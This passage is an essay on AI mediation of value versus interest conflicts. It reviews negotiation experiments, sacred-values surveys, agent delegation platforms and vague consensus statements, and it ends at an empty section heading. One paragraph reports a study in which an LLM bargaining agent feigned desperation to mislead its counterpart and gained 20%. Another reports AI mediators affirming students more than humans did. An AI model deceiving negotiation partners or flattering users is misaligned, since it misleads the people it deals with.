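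Part of that gap may reflect different priorities rather than mistakes. The scoring counts every fact equally, but a group that cared most about transport could reasonably prefer a different city. Even when a task is scored as having a correct answer, people have to decide how much each fact matters. An AI facilitator could probably bring Ruth's experience of missed depression to the panel's attention, but the other members would still have to decide how many such cases would be too many.

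### Trading across issues

When people disagree about interests, a mediator can use differences in what they care about. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, are arguing about noise at night and about who pays to repair a shared wall. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they care about them. Anna puts 70 on noise and 30 on costs, and Ben does the reverse.

If they split both issues evenly, Anna gets 35 points for noise and 15 for costs, a total of 50, and Ben also gets 50. If Anna gets her way on noise and Ben gets his on costs, each gets 70. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling. Neither neighbour had to change their mind about anything, and the 40 points they gain between them come entirely from the difference in their priorities. If both had put 70 points on noise, the same trade would have given one of them 70 and the other 30, the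 same total as an even split.

People often miss these exchanges because they hide their priorities. If Anna admits that she hardly cares about the costs, Ben may take the concession and offer nothing for it. In caucus mediation, she can admit it to the mediator alone.

Hale and Gratch measured how much room a dispute leaves for trading. Their measure, integrative potential, compares the two parties' lists of points, *x* and *y*:

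integrative potential = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two parties' points on each issue and adds the results. For Anna and Ben, that is 70 × 30 + 30 × 70 = 4,200. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, which gives 70² + 30² = 5,800. The fraction is about 0.72, and subtracting it from 1 gives an integrative potential of about 0.28. Two people with identical priorities would score 0, and two people who each cared about only one issue, but not the same one, would score 1.

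### An angry buyer and an angry seller

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 Americans each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered it for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle whether the buyer got a refund, what happened to each review, and who apologised. Before the talks, each participant divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered to them. They earned a larger bonus if the deal gave them what they cared about most.

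GPT-4o always played the buyer and had 57 of its 100 points on the refund. The average seller put about 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on removing the buyer's review, and divided the rest between keeping their own review and receiving an apology. If this seller gave a full refund but won everything else, the buyer would get 57 points and the seller about 61, both more than the 50 each would get from an even split.

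Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator who was also recruited online, and 59 had none. In the AI version, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene after each message, and the full model wrote an intervention if the rating was above seven out of ten. Both kinds of mediator could see how the parties had divided their points.

Hale and Gratch measured emotion by having another language model score the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. On average, negative emotion fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly around the human mediators' messages. To check whether sellers were calming down on their own, they also looked at the moments in the unmediated disputes when the AI would have intervened, and again found no significant change. The model's scores matched human judgements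 moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear, so the result is more convincing for anger.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. The AI's advantage over the human mediators in the two sides' combined points seemed to grow with the integrative potential of the dispute, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05). The pattern was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyers'. A walk-away counted as zero points, so any gain could come from better deals, more deals or both.

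The AI mediator proposed a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, and the human mediators did so at 7%. The humans' proposals also tended to be vague. One human mediator told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises". The AI suggested complete packages, such as a return for a full refund with the buyer paying the postage. Hale and Gratch think these proposals may explain the joint gains, but their experiment did not test that.

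The AI mediator did not significantly reduce the number of failed talks. Sellers and buyers walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, and a trained professional might have done better than both them and the AI. The sellers were also arguing with a machine, so the effects might differ in a dispute between two people.

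Even this dispute involved more than money. In one of the failed sessions with a human mediator, the two sides had nearly agreed that the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund. The talks then broke down over the reviews and the apology, and the seller accused the buyer of dishonesty. In another dispute, the AI mediator proposed that the buyer apologise briefly and that the seller remove a review and give the buyer 20% in store credit. That may be a sensible way to end a quarrel about a jersey, but it treats an apology as something that can be exchanged for store credit. In a dispute over a sacred value, an offer like that could be a taboo trade-off.

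Research on AI agents that bargain for one side has also concentrated on interests. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had language models divide a shared resource, trade goods and haggle over prices. An agent that pretended to be desperate could improve its result by 20% against the standard GPT-4. The models are now old, but the tactic shows that an agent can do better in these tests by misleading the other side about how badly it needs the money. Such a tactic would not settle Ruth's objection to the bill, which does not depend on how much Daniel's side needs it.

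### When one issue has no price

Illes describes a real dispute that began, like Anna and Ben's, with noise at night. A man complained that the married couple next door had ignored his requests to be quieter. By listening to him, the mediator learned that he was reporting domestic violence. He wanted justice for the woman, she wanted him to stay out of it, and her husband had no interest in mediation. If a mediator had given this man 100 points to divide, he might have put 70 on noise, and the mediator might then have looked for something he would accept in return for more noise.

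Assigning points fails even when a mediator has identified the real issue. Suppose Ruth puts 90 points on keeping the ban on assisted dying and 10 on new hospice beds. She would lose 9 points under a bill that allowed a tenth of eligible patients to receive the drug, since she would keep nine-tenths of what she wanted. If the same bill funded all the beds, she would gain 10. The net gain of one point implies that Ruth should accept the deal, but she would see it as permission to kill some patients in exchange for beds.

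Changing the numbers does not solve the problem, because however many points Ruth gives the beds, some breach of the ban will be small enough to subtract fewer points than the beds add. She could rule out every such exchange only by giving the beds zero points, and then the table would wrongly show that she doesn't care about hospices. Ruth actually compares two deals by their effect on the ban, and considers the beds only if the deals are equal on that. Points that are added together cannot express this rule. A mediator can still look for trades among deals that don't affect the ban, but the bill does affect it.

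The largest recent benchmark for AI mediators, *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless assigns points to every issue. It has 40 scenarios built from real disputes in eight areas, including healthcare, public policy and international conflict. Language models play all the disputants, and each has 100 points divided among the topics, which the researchers say keeps the disagreement "non-trivial yet resolvable". Unlike the mediators in the jersey experiment, the AI mediator doesn't see the points and has to infer them from the conversation.

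Yun and colleagues kept only scenarios that had failed three times without a mediator, then measured how much of the remaining gap each mediator closed. A mediator that raises the agreement score from the 0.4 the parties would reach alone to 0.6 has closed 0.2 of the missing 0.6, or a third. The best of the eight models closed 34.4% on average. The models did best on commercial disputes, where they closed 41.3%, and worst on disputes within organisations, where they closed 16.6%. The two commercial models in the test were small, cheap versions, so stronger ones might do better. But a higher score would still show only that an AI can mediate between simulated people who are willing to trade everything.

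### Offers that make things worse

A points table also assumes that people can only find a deal more attractive when something they want is added to it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, using surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Unlike the peacebuilders who worked with Konya and colleagues, all these participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some also ruled out any exchange, however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around four-fifths of the refugees.

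Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw the deal alone, a third saw it with an added material benefit, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Three of the deals had these terms:

| Participants | Compromise in every version | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | Recognise a sacred Jewish right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
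| Israeli settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for a century | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

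The material benefit made people who opposed the compromise but did not treat the issue as sacred less angry and less supportive of violent opposition to the deal, as a points table would predict. It made the moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In a second experiment with the settlers, offering a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war, instead of money, also increased the absolutists' opposition.

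The symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition even though they were meant to change nothing practical. In the settlers' deal, for instance, Israel would not take in any refugees, so the Palestinians would be giving up a claim that they could not act on under the deal anyway. Such concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students. Participants did not become noticeably more confident that the deal would work, which suggests that they were responding to the concession itself.

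Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students and unrealistic scenarios, had led some researchers to suspect that people abandon sacred values when offered enough in return. Ginges and colleagues studied people with a great deal at stake, which makes their results harder to dismiss. But the deals were hypothetical, and the surveys measured feelings and predictions, not what people would do. The symbolic concessions made extreme reactions less common but may not have led anyone to accept the deal.

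Some professional mediators report experiences that do not fit these findings. In Illes's interviews, a few said that threatening to end the sessions, or reminding the parties what a court case would cost, had helped. If the values in those conflicts were sacred, bringing up money should have caused outrage. Illes suggests that the pressure may have given people an excuse to yield without feeling that they had betrayed their values. She also suggests that they may have been arguing about resources all along, and had presented their demands as principles because principles sound less negotiable.

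This makes it hard for an AI mediator to know when to propose a trade. Two people can take the same position on a bill and react in opposite ways to the same offer. The mediator could ask each person privately whether any benefit, however large, would make them compromise. That would be easy to add to a system that already interviews people one at a time, but someone who is bargaining has a reason to falsely say no. A mediator that proposes trades as often as Hale and Gratch's did would still need to be cautious with anyone who says no, because a better offer can do more damage than a poor one if the person really is an absolutist.

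### Thinking well of an opponent

In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) compared value conflicts with resource conflicts, though without AI. They had 127 pairs of people each negotiate one kind of conflict. Some pairs first thought positively about their opponent, some were reminded of an identity they shared, some heard about the downsides of failing to settle, and some had no intervention. Pairs generally reached worse joint outcomes in value conflicts, partly because the two groups differed in how much they tried to force their demands through and how much they traded across issues.

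This pattern reversed when pairs first thought positively about their opponents, a technique called other-affirmation. These pairs reached better joint outcomes in value conflicts than in resource conflicts. Stressing a shared identity did not improve outcomes in value conflicts. Harinck and Druckman conclude that showing concern for the other person may work better than stressing what the two have in common.

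Most AI mediators look for what people have in common, and so do many human mediators. Seven of the nineteen mediators in Illes's interviews mentioned emphasising common interests, while only three mentioned other-affirmation. A shared identity is different from a shared position, so the experiment does not show that searching for common ground fails. It also had only about sixteen pairs in each of its eight conditions, so the reversal needs a larger test. The values in the experiment may not have been sacred, since the researchers could score the outcomes of both kinds of conflict.

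A follow-up, *Values and interests* (Harinck and Druckman, 2019), suggests that the technique has to suit the mediator's style. The study combined explicit or implicit other-affirmation with a directive or facilitative mediator. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator led to the best joint outcomes. Explicit affirmation also seemed to work well with a facilitative mediator, though the evidence was weaker. An AI that proposes its own packages is fairly directive, so asking Ruth outright to list Daniel's virtues might be the wrong way to begin.

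Good terms may also fail to satisfy people who are negotiating over values. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, found that people negotiating over values thought less of a negotiation than people pursuing practical benefits did, even when both got the same result. They also had less respect for the other person as an equal. A mediator that measured only the result would miss these differences. Encouraging people beforehand to look for solutions that suited both sides counteracted both effects.

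An AI could easily prompt other-affirmation by asking Ruth in private what she respects about how Daniel cared for his father, and the answer would still be her own. But chatbots are more likely to affirm the person they are talking to. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had students prepare for a quarrel with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen talked to a professional mediator. Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that the outcome would suit everyone.

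The AI predicted the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, but it also affirmed the students more often, in 36.6% of its messages compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages. On a five-point scale, students rated the three issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI and 0.36 points less important after talking to a human. Students who had talked to the AI also felt better prepared to stay true to their principles. That could help someone who gives in too easily, but in a value conflict it could make both sides more rigid before they meet.

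Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, but trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The students never negotiated, so neither version shows whether the preparation would have led to a better deal.

### Who has to make the concession

Other-affirmation happens in a person's own mind, so it may not matter who prompts it, but the effect of a symbolic concession probably depends on who makes it. In every deal that Ginges and colleagues tested, the adversary made the concession, and it involved something the adversary held sacred. The Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told the researchers in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for the events of 1948, and then the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. An apology from a mediator would not have met that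 demand.

*Beyond need satisfaction* gives some experimental support for this. It starts from the theory that victims need to regain a sense of power before they can reconcile, while wrongdoers need to feel morally accepted again. In two role-play experiments, one about a wrong between roommates, either the other party or a neutral third party sent participants messages meant to meet these needs. The paper concludes that such messages do little to restore trust when a third party sends them. The mediators were human, and an AI that has never been wronged or done wrong seems unlikely to do better.

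The philosopher Nick Smith's account of apology explains why. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Smith's most complete form of apology requires the speaker to accept responsibility for the wrong and to have the standing to accept blame for it. An AI mediator has no such standing in a dispute between other people, so it could not apologise to Ruth on Daniel's behalf. *Who's Sorry Now* adds that an apology can lack some of Smith's features and still be legitimate, so an AI could perhaps apologise for its own bad summary.

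An AI could still help Daniel make a concession himself. Suppose the panel's draft bill describes assisted dying as a right, and Daniel offers to call it an exception to the state's duty to protect life. The same patients would qualify under the same safeguards, but Daniel would give up a word he cares about, and Ruth would hear him recognise the principle she is defending. The AI could learn from Ruth in private that the word matters, ask Daniel whether he could do without it, and suggest that he make the offer to her in person.

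Ruth would probably still vote against the bill, though she might be less angry if it passed. The offer might also lose its effect if she learned that an AI had thought of it, or that Daniel had only clicked "accept". None of the experiments on symbolic concessions tested whether a concession still works when an AI has drafted it for the person making it.

### Agents that concede for absent people

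The problem becomes harder when an AI speaks for someone who is not taking part. On the public platform that *Habermolt* describes, an agent interviews its user, stores notes on their views, and can then write opinions and rank group statements while the user is away. The platform had gathered 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. *Habermolt* does not address whether an agent may give up one of its user's values, but an agent can do so through how it ranks statements. If Ruth's agent ranked a statement allowing assisted dying in narrow circumstances above one that allowed it more widely, it might help the narrower statement win in her name.

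Delegating interests is fairly safe, since Anna could tell an agent her points, set a limit on what she will pay for the wall, and check the deal against both. If the agent makes a mistake, she loses some money. But if an agent agreed to an exception to the ban on killing, it would have done something in Ruth's name that she considers wrong, and she could not make up for it by winning on another issue.

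People let lawyers and diplomats make concessions of principle for them, and in Ginges and colleagues' hypothetical deals, the concessions came from governments or whole peoples. But these representatives have a mandate and answer to the people they represent. An AI agent could have a comparable mandate if it had to ask its user before accepting anything that affected a value the user had marked as non-negotiable. It could then bargain over everything else without asking.

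*Habermolt* instead relies on users to make corrections afterwards. Users can change an opinion or ranking at any time, and a weekly email shows them the recent action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence that they accepted what the agent had said for them. Correcting the stored notes does not change the agent's earlier contributions to other discussions.

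The agents sometimes seem to miss what is distinctive about a person. Opinions they wrote alone were more alike (0.745, where 1 means the same) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The developers suspect that the language model's own view of a topic is influencing the opinions. If so, an agent could concede a value because it never recorded that the user held it.

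The platform also places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent reviews it. This default is neutral for a statement about the colour of a bus shelter, but it could temporarily place a proposal Ruth finds abhorrent above half the alternatives in her ranking.

In practice, the agents may seldom have to concede anything, because the winning statements require so little. The developers compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two language models score how well each represented the participants and how far a policymaker could act on it. The platform's method was the most representative, but it scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single prompt for a specific statement scored 3.9 and 2.9 but produced a less representative result.

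### A test of both kinds of conflict

No known experiment directly compares AI mediation of value conflicts with AI mediation of interest conflicts. Two studies with simulated parties come fairly close. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compares disputes by cause, such as missing information, scarce resources or misconduct, but has no category for values. In its simulations, 47% of the resource conflicts ended in success. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains AI agents with opposing values to negotiate, using 25 pairs of characters. But two of these values, that the cheapest option is always best and that speed matters most, are closer to strong preferences than to sacred values. The training also counts a negotiation as successful when both agents explicitly accept the same plan, so a negotiation in which one agent rightly refused to give way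 would count as a failure.

An experiment could answer this question by giving people two versions of the same dispute. Two neighbours might disagree about noise that lasts until midnight on Fridays. In one version the noise comes from a home business, and in the other it comes from a prayer meeting. The hours, the volume and the possible deals would be identical, so any difference in the results would come from what the noise means to the people involved. The researchers would recruit pairs who actually hold opposing views about prayer meetings and ask each person beforehand whether any benefit could make them compromise.

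Some pairs would have no mediator, some a trained human, and some an AI that proposes trades, as Hale and Gratch's did. A fourth group would have an AI that first asks people what they respect in each other and then helps them find symbolic concessions. In half of this group's disputes the other neighbour would make the concession in person, and in the other half the AI would announce it, to show whether the concession counts only when it comes from the adversary.

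Besides counting agreements, the researchers would need to record anger, respect for the other person and whether anyone felt they had betrayed a principle. Some weeks later, they would also need to ask whether the neighbours were keeping to the deal. If methods for settling interests also work for values, the AI that proposes trades should help about equally in both versions of the dispute. If Ginges and colleagues' findings apply here, it should help in the dispute over the home business but worsen the one over the prayer meeting, at least among people who had ruled out any compromise.

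The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Comparing just the trade-proposing AI with no mediator, in both versions of the dispute, would require four conditions. The researchers would need about 125 pairs in each condition, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the AI's effect between the two versions. Harinck and Druckman had 127 pairs across eight conditions, and Hale and Gratch had 164 people, each arguing with a machine.

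## Whether an agreed statement settles anything

If all twelve members of the assisted dying panel endorse a group statement, they may have settled their disagreement, or they may have found wording that leaves it unresolved. They can't check this the way two neighbours can check a deal about noise, by listening on a Friday night. Which of these has happened depends on what the statement rules out, what the members do next and whether they still agree later.

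### Why vague wording can win

Suppose the panel is considering four laws. One keeps the ban on assisted dying and pays for more hospices. The others allow assisted dying for people with less than three months to live, for people with less than six months to live (the bill before parliament), or for anyone with a terminal illness. Five members prefer the ban, two the three-month limit, three the six-month limit and two no time limit. The seven who want some form of assisted dying would all vote for the bill. A mediator offers three drafts:

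| Draft | Laws it permits | Members whose preferred law it permits |
|---|---|---|
| "Parliament should allow assisted dying, with a limit of six months to live." | Six-month limit | 3 |
| "Parliament should allow assisted dying in cases of terminal illness, with strong safeguards." | Three-month limit, six-month limit, no time limit | 7 |
| "Every dying person deserves dignity, compassionate care and strong protection from pressure." | All four, including the ban | 12 |

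If members endorse any statement that permits the law they prefer, the last draft wins, although it doesn't help parliament choose a law. This doesn't depend on the numbers, because anyone who endorses one draft would also endorse a draft that permits the same laws and more. A system that searches for the most popular wording would therefore never lose support by making the text more general, even if nobody intended it to produce vague statements.

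But people may not read statements that way. Ruth might endorse a statement only if it also rules out the law she likes least, and the sentence about dignity rules out no law. If every member applied that test, and the seven supporters of assisted dying liked the ban least, the middle draft would still get seven endorsements and the sentence about dignity would get none. So whether the vaguest statement gets the most endorsements depends on what people look for when they rate it.

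Tessler and colleagues warn in their follow-up paper that using the Habermas Machine with large groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". It would also be harder to tell whether a paragraph combining a thousand opinions reflects them or includes some that the model made up. In the small groups tested so far, however, outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those of the human mediators.

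A statement can be more informative than an amateur's text and still leave a lot open. In the virtual citizens' assembly, one group's statement on prisons called for fewer prison sentences and more punishment in the community. It also said "there may be a need to build more prisons to reduce overcrowding", provided that rehabilitation did not suffer. The statement rules out sending more people to prison, but ministers could cite it either for or against a prison-building programme.

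Some designers try to force their systems to be specific. The instructions in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) tell the language model to take a single clear stance and make the level of detail "VERY HIGH". The system also rejects statements below a minimum length, a crude safeguard because long statements can be vague too. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that could be popular but poor. Separate scores at least make the trade-off between quality and support visible. *Habermolt* reports a similar trade-off, in which the method that represented participants best produced statements that policymakers could hardly act on.

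### Whether vague statements do win

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support, but their data did not show this. They define ambiguity as disagreement about how a text applies to concrete cases. For each case, a set of raters judge whether the text permits or prohibits it. If *x* is their average judgement, where 1 means "permits", 0 means "prohibits" and 0.5 means that the text does neither, the disagreement about that case is

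4*x*(1 − *x*)

A case's score is 1 when the raters split evenly between "permits" and "prohibits", and also when they all think the text does neither. It falls to 0.36 when nine in ten say "permits" and the rest say "prohibits", and to 0 when they all say "permits" or all say "prohibits". The text's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases. In most of the study, a language model generated the cases and played thirty raters with different backgrounds and interests.

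The researchers applied the measure to four Polis consultations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted each consultation's participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each comment by its support in the less supportive group, as max-min agreement does. More ambiguous comments did not score higher in any of the four consultations, and in the one on energy they tended to rank slightly lower.

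Dong and colleagues also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly for ambiguity. In discussions where members started on opposing sides, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents, perhaps because it reassured neither side about what would happen in practice.

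This is the best available evidence against the vagueness argument, but it doesn't refute that argument. Each of the 612 statements had won in its own group, so comparing them doesn't show whether a vague draft would beat a specific one in the same group of five. The simulated raters are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. When Americans from across the political spectrum applied twenty university speech policies to real campus controversies, the resulting ambiguity scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with the simulated ones.

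The measure also captures a different property from the one in the panel's example. If every rater thought the sentence about dignity permitted all four laws, they would agree on how it applies, so its ambiguity score would be 0. By this measure it would be as clear as a precise statute. The score would be high if Ruth thought the sentence prohibited the bill and Daniel thought it prohibited the ban, or if both thought it neither permitted nor prohibited any of the laws. The score can therefore identify a text that people read in opposite ways or cannot apply, but not one that everybody agrees permits everything.

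Language models judge vagueness poorly when asked about it directly. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded vague but were easy to apply, and others that sounded precise but divided the raters. The models ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. A rule that new commercial buildings must have net-zero emissions, for example, sounds exact, but a developer and an environmental campaigner could disagree about whether buying carbon offsets counts. A mediator that checked its own drafts this way could approve the ones most likely to cause disputes later.

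### What an agreement index can miss

The group agreement index, which rose by about eight points after sessions with the Habermas Machine, has a different weakness. It depends only on which side of neutral people are on, not on how far they are from it. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the index for a group of five can jump from 20 to 60 when one person moves from 3 to 5 and nobody else moves.

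Other changes do not affect the index. Revel used another measure of convergence, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group. This measure detects some changes that the index misses, but it too misses some changes.

| What happens | Ratings before | Ratings after | Agreement index | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person changes sides | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 20 → 60 | 2 → 2 |
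| Everyone's support weakens | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| Both sides become more moderate | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 20 → 20 | 6 → 2 |
| Four people change sides | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants changed places relative to one another rather than simply shifting together. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing each person's change in rating alongside the index.

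A bigger difficulty is that the plain position people rate can be as vague as any group statement. By the end of the virtual citizens' assembly, for example, 75% agreed that Britain should try to reduce the number of people in prison. Dong and colleagues used a language model to turn the groups' statements on this question into concrete proposals, including a presumption against sentences of under twelve months for minor, non-violent offences. Someone could easily agree with the general aim and still reject that law, and the assembly's members never had to say whether they supported it.

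The participants' own accounts also leave room for doubt. Tessler and colleagues report that in 66.6% of discussions in their main experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. But in 60.3% they said their view had not changed. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases a participant preferred the group's text without having changed their mind. The machine may have worded their view better than they had, or the text may have been broad enough to fit it.

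### Whether the agreement lasts

No known study has followed up months later with a group that used an AI mediator to check what its members think or whether they acted on their statement. The closest evidence comes from AI that tries to persuade people one at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

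Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether persuasion lasts. People in the UK discussed a policy by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated it again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

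If mediated changes of opinion faded as quickly, the eight-point rise in the agreement index would shrink to about one point. This is only an illustration, because a mediator doesn't argue for one side and people may hold on longer to a position they helped write. But a person who has moved from 3 to 5 doesn't have far to move back.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI about the charity gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had discussed something unrelated. The researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect.

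Changes in how people hold their views might last longer than changes in the views themselves. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI increased people's intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong), and that the gain was just as large two weeks later. Two weeks is a short time, though, and people who accept that they might be wrong can still disagree about issues such as assisted dying.

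Even if Ruth and Daniel both returned to their old views, they could still keep to a compromise, as parties to a contract do when they no longer like its terms. But they can keep to it only if the statement committed them to something.

### The case for deliberate vagueness

Diplomats often choose vague words on purpose, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. It lets each side claim it has conceded nothing on the hardest point, so the parties can postpone that argument and make progress elsewhere. Perhaps the best-known example followed the war of June 1967, in which Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria.

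The UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and affirmed the right of every state in the area to live in peace within secure and recognised boundaries. The omission of "the" or "all the" before "territories" was deliberate. Two days before the vote, the Soviet delegate had told the Council that withdrawal from "all the Arab territories" was the crux of the problem. But Hugh Foot, the British diplomat who proposed the text, refused to allow amendments, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Security Council Adopts Resolution 242*. All fifteen members voted for the resolution.

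The argument about the missing "the" continued after the vote. Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* explains that the French version contains the definite article, but the Council voted on the English one. Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967* reports that Israel understands the text to mean withdrawal from some of the territory, while almost all other UN members understand it to mean withdrawal from all of it. Dean Rusk, then the American secretary of state, later said that his government had wanted the wording "left a little vague" so that negotiators could straighten out the border. He had never contemplated Israel keeping large areas, and he warned that the disagreement could lead to serious trouble.

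The fighting had ended five months before the resolution was adopted, and another war broke out in 1973. But the resolution's vagueness allowed governments with opposing aims to use it as a starting point. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, and Israel withdrew from the Sinai peninsula. Jordan and Israel made peace in 1994. EBSCO describes the resolution as a "launching pad" for negotiation and not a legal document to enforce, and by that standard it partly succeeded.

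The West Bank shows the harm an ambiguous agreement can do. Each side could go on treating its own reading as what the Council had agreed, so neither had to admit that it was asking for a concession. The delay favored Israel, which held the land while the argument went on. Nabil Shaath, then the Palestinian foreign minister, complained that Israel had come to use the resolution "as a way to procrastinate". Still, the missing word "all" did not cause the conflict. The governments already disagreed about the land, and a draft that included the word might not have passed. Nobody can say whether the ambiguity did more good than harm, because nobody knows how the years after 1967 would have gone without an agreed text.

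The delegates knew what they were voting for. They had negotiated hard over that clause, and they asked the secretary-general to appoint a representative to continue the work. Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements on abstract principles also leave the details for later. But when an AI mediator shows the panel a fluent paragraph, Ruth may not know that Daniel reads it differently, and the mediator may have no plan for when they find out.

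Vagueness also does more harm in a criminal law than in a truce. A doctor who helps a patient die needs to know beforehand whether she could go to prison. Dong and colleagues point out that American courts can strike down a criminal statute if people have to guess what it means. If the panel leaves the question open, parliament will have to answer it before any doctor can safely act.

### How to recognise smoothing over

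In 1995, voters in Quebec narrowly rejected a proposal for sovereignty whose wording left real doubt about what a "yes" would mean. A Canadian law passed in 2000 lets the House of Commons judge whether the question in a sovereignty referendum is clear before a province votes on it. A mediator could similarly ask people whether a group statement is clear before they endorse it.

Before the final vote, each panel member would privately say which of the four laws the statement forbids. Suppose seven members think the sentence about dignity permits the six-month bill and five think it forbids the bill. Dong and colleagues' formula gives a disagreement of 0.97, almost the maximum. The disagreement would be 0 if all twelve thought the statement permitted every law, so the mediator would also need to count how many laws it forbids. The mediator could then ask Ruth how she expects Daniel to answer.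 If she correctly predicts that he reads the text differently, they are using vagueness knowingly, as the diplomats did. If his answer surprises her, the mediator has hidden their disagreement from her.

The group would then choose one of the laws. No statement can settle every case in advance, so the options should be laws that parliament might pass, not puzzles designed to divide people. Other groups would choose without first writing a statement. If the groups with a statement were as split as the groups without one, the statement would not have helped them decide.

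Some months later, a researcher would ask everyone again what they think of the law, what the statement forbids and whether they still accept the result. The answers should differ according to how the dispute ended:

| How the dispute ended | What members think the statement forbids | Choice of law | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | They give the same answer, and it forbids some laws | Most prefer the same law | They still prefer it |
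| Compromise | They give the same answer, and it forbids some laws | They accept the same law but would prefer others | They still accept it, though their preferences have not changed |
| Acknowledged disagreement | They agree that it leaves the choice open | They split where the statement said they would | They still describe the split in the same way |
| Smoothing over | They give conflicting answers, or think it forbids nothing | They split although the statement suggested agreement | Each side cites the statement against the other, or nobody uses it |

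An AI could reduce the work these tests take. Dong and colleagues' system takes two versions of a policy and invents cases that one allows and the other forbids, which quickly shows where the two differ in practice. But the panel members should judge the cases themselves, since simulated raters match people only moderately well.

Asking such questions before a vote could also remove an ambiguity that a group needs. If the delegates in 1967 had been required to list the territories, they might not have agreed on a resolution. That is a reason to let people in a war or a hostage crisis decline the test. The assisted dying panel faces no such emergency, and parliament asked for its advice because parliament has to choose a law.

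## How the mediator's framing can decide the question

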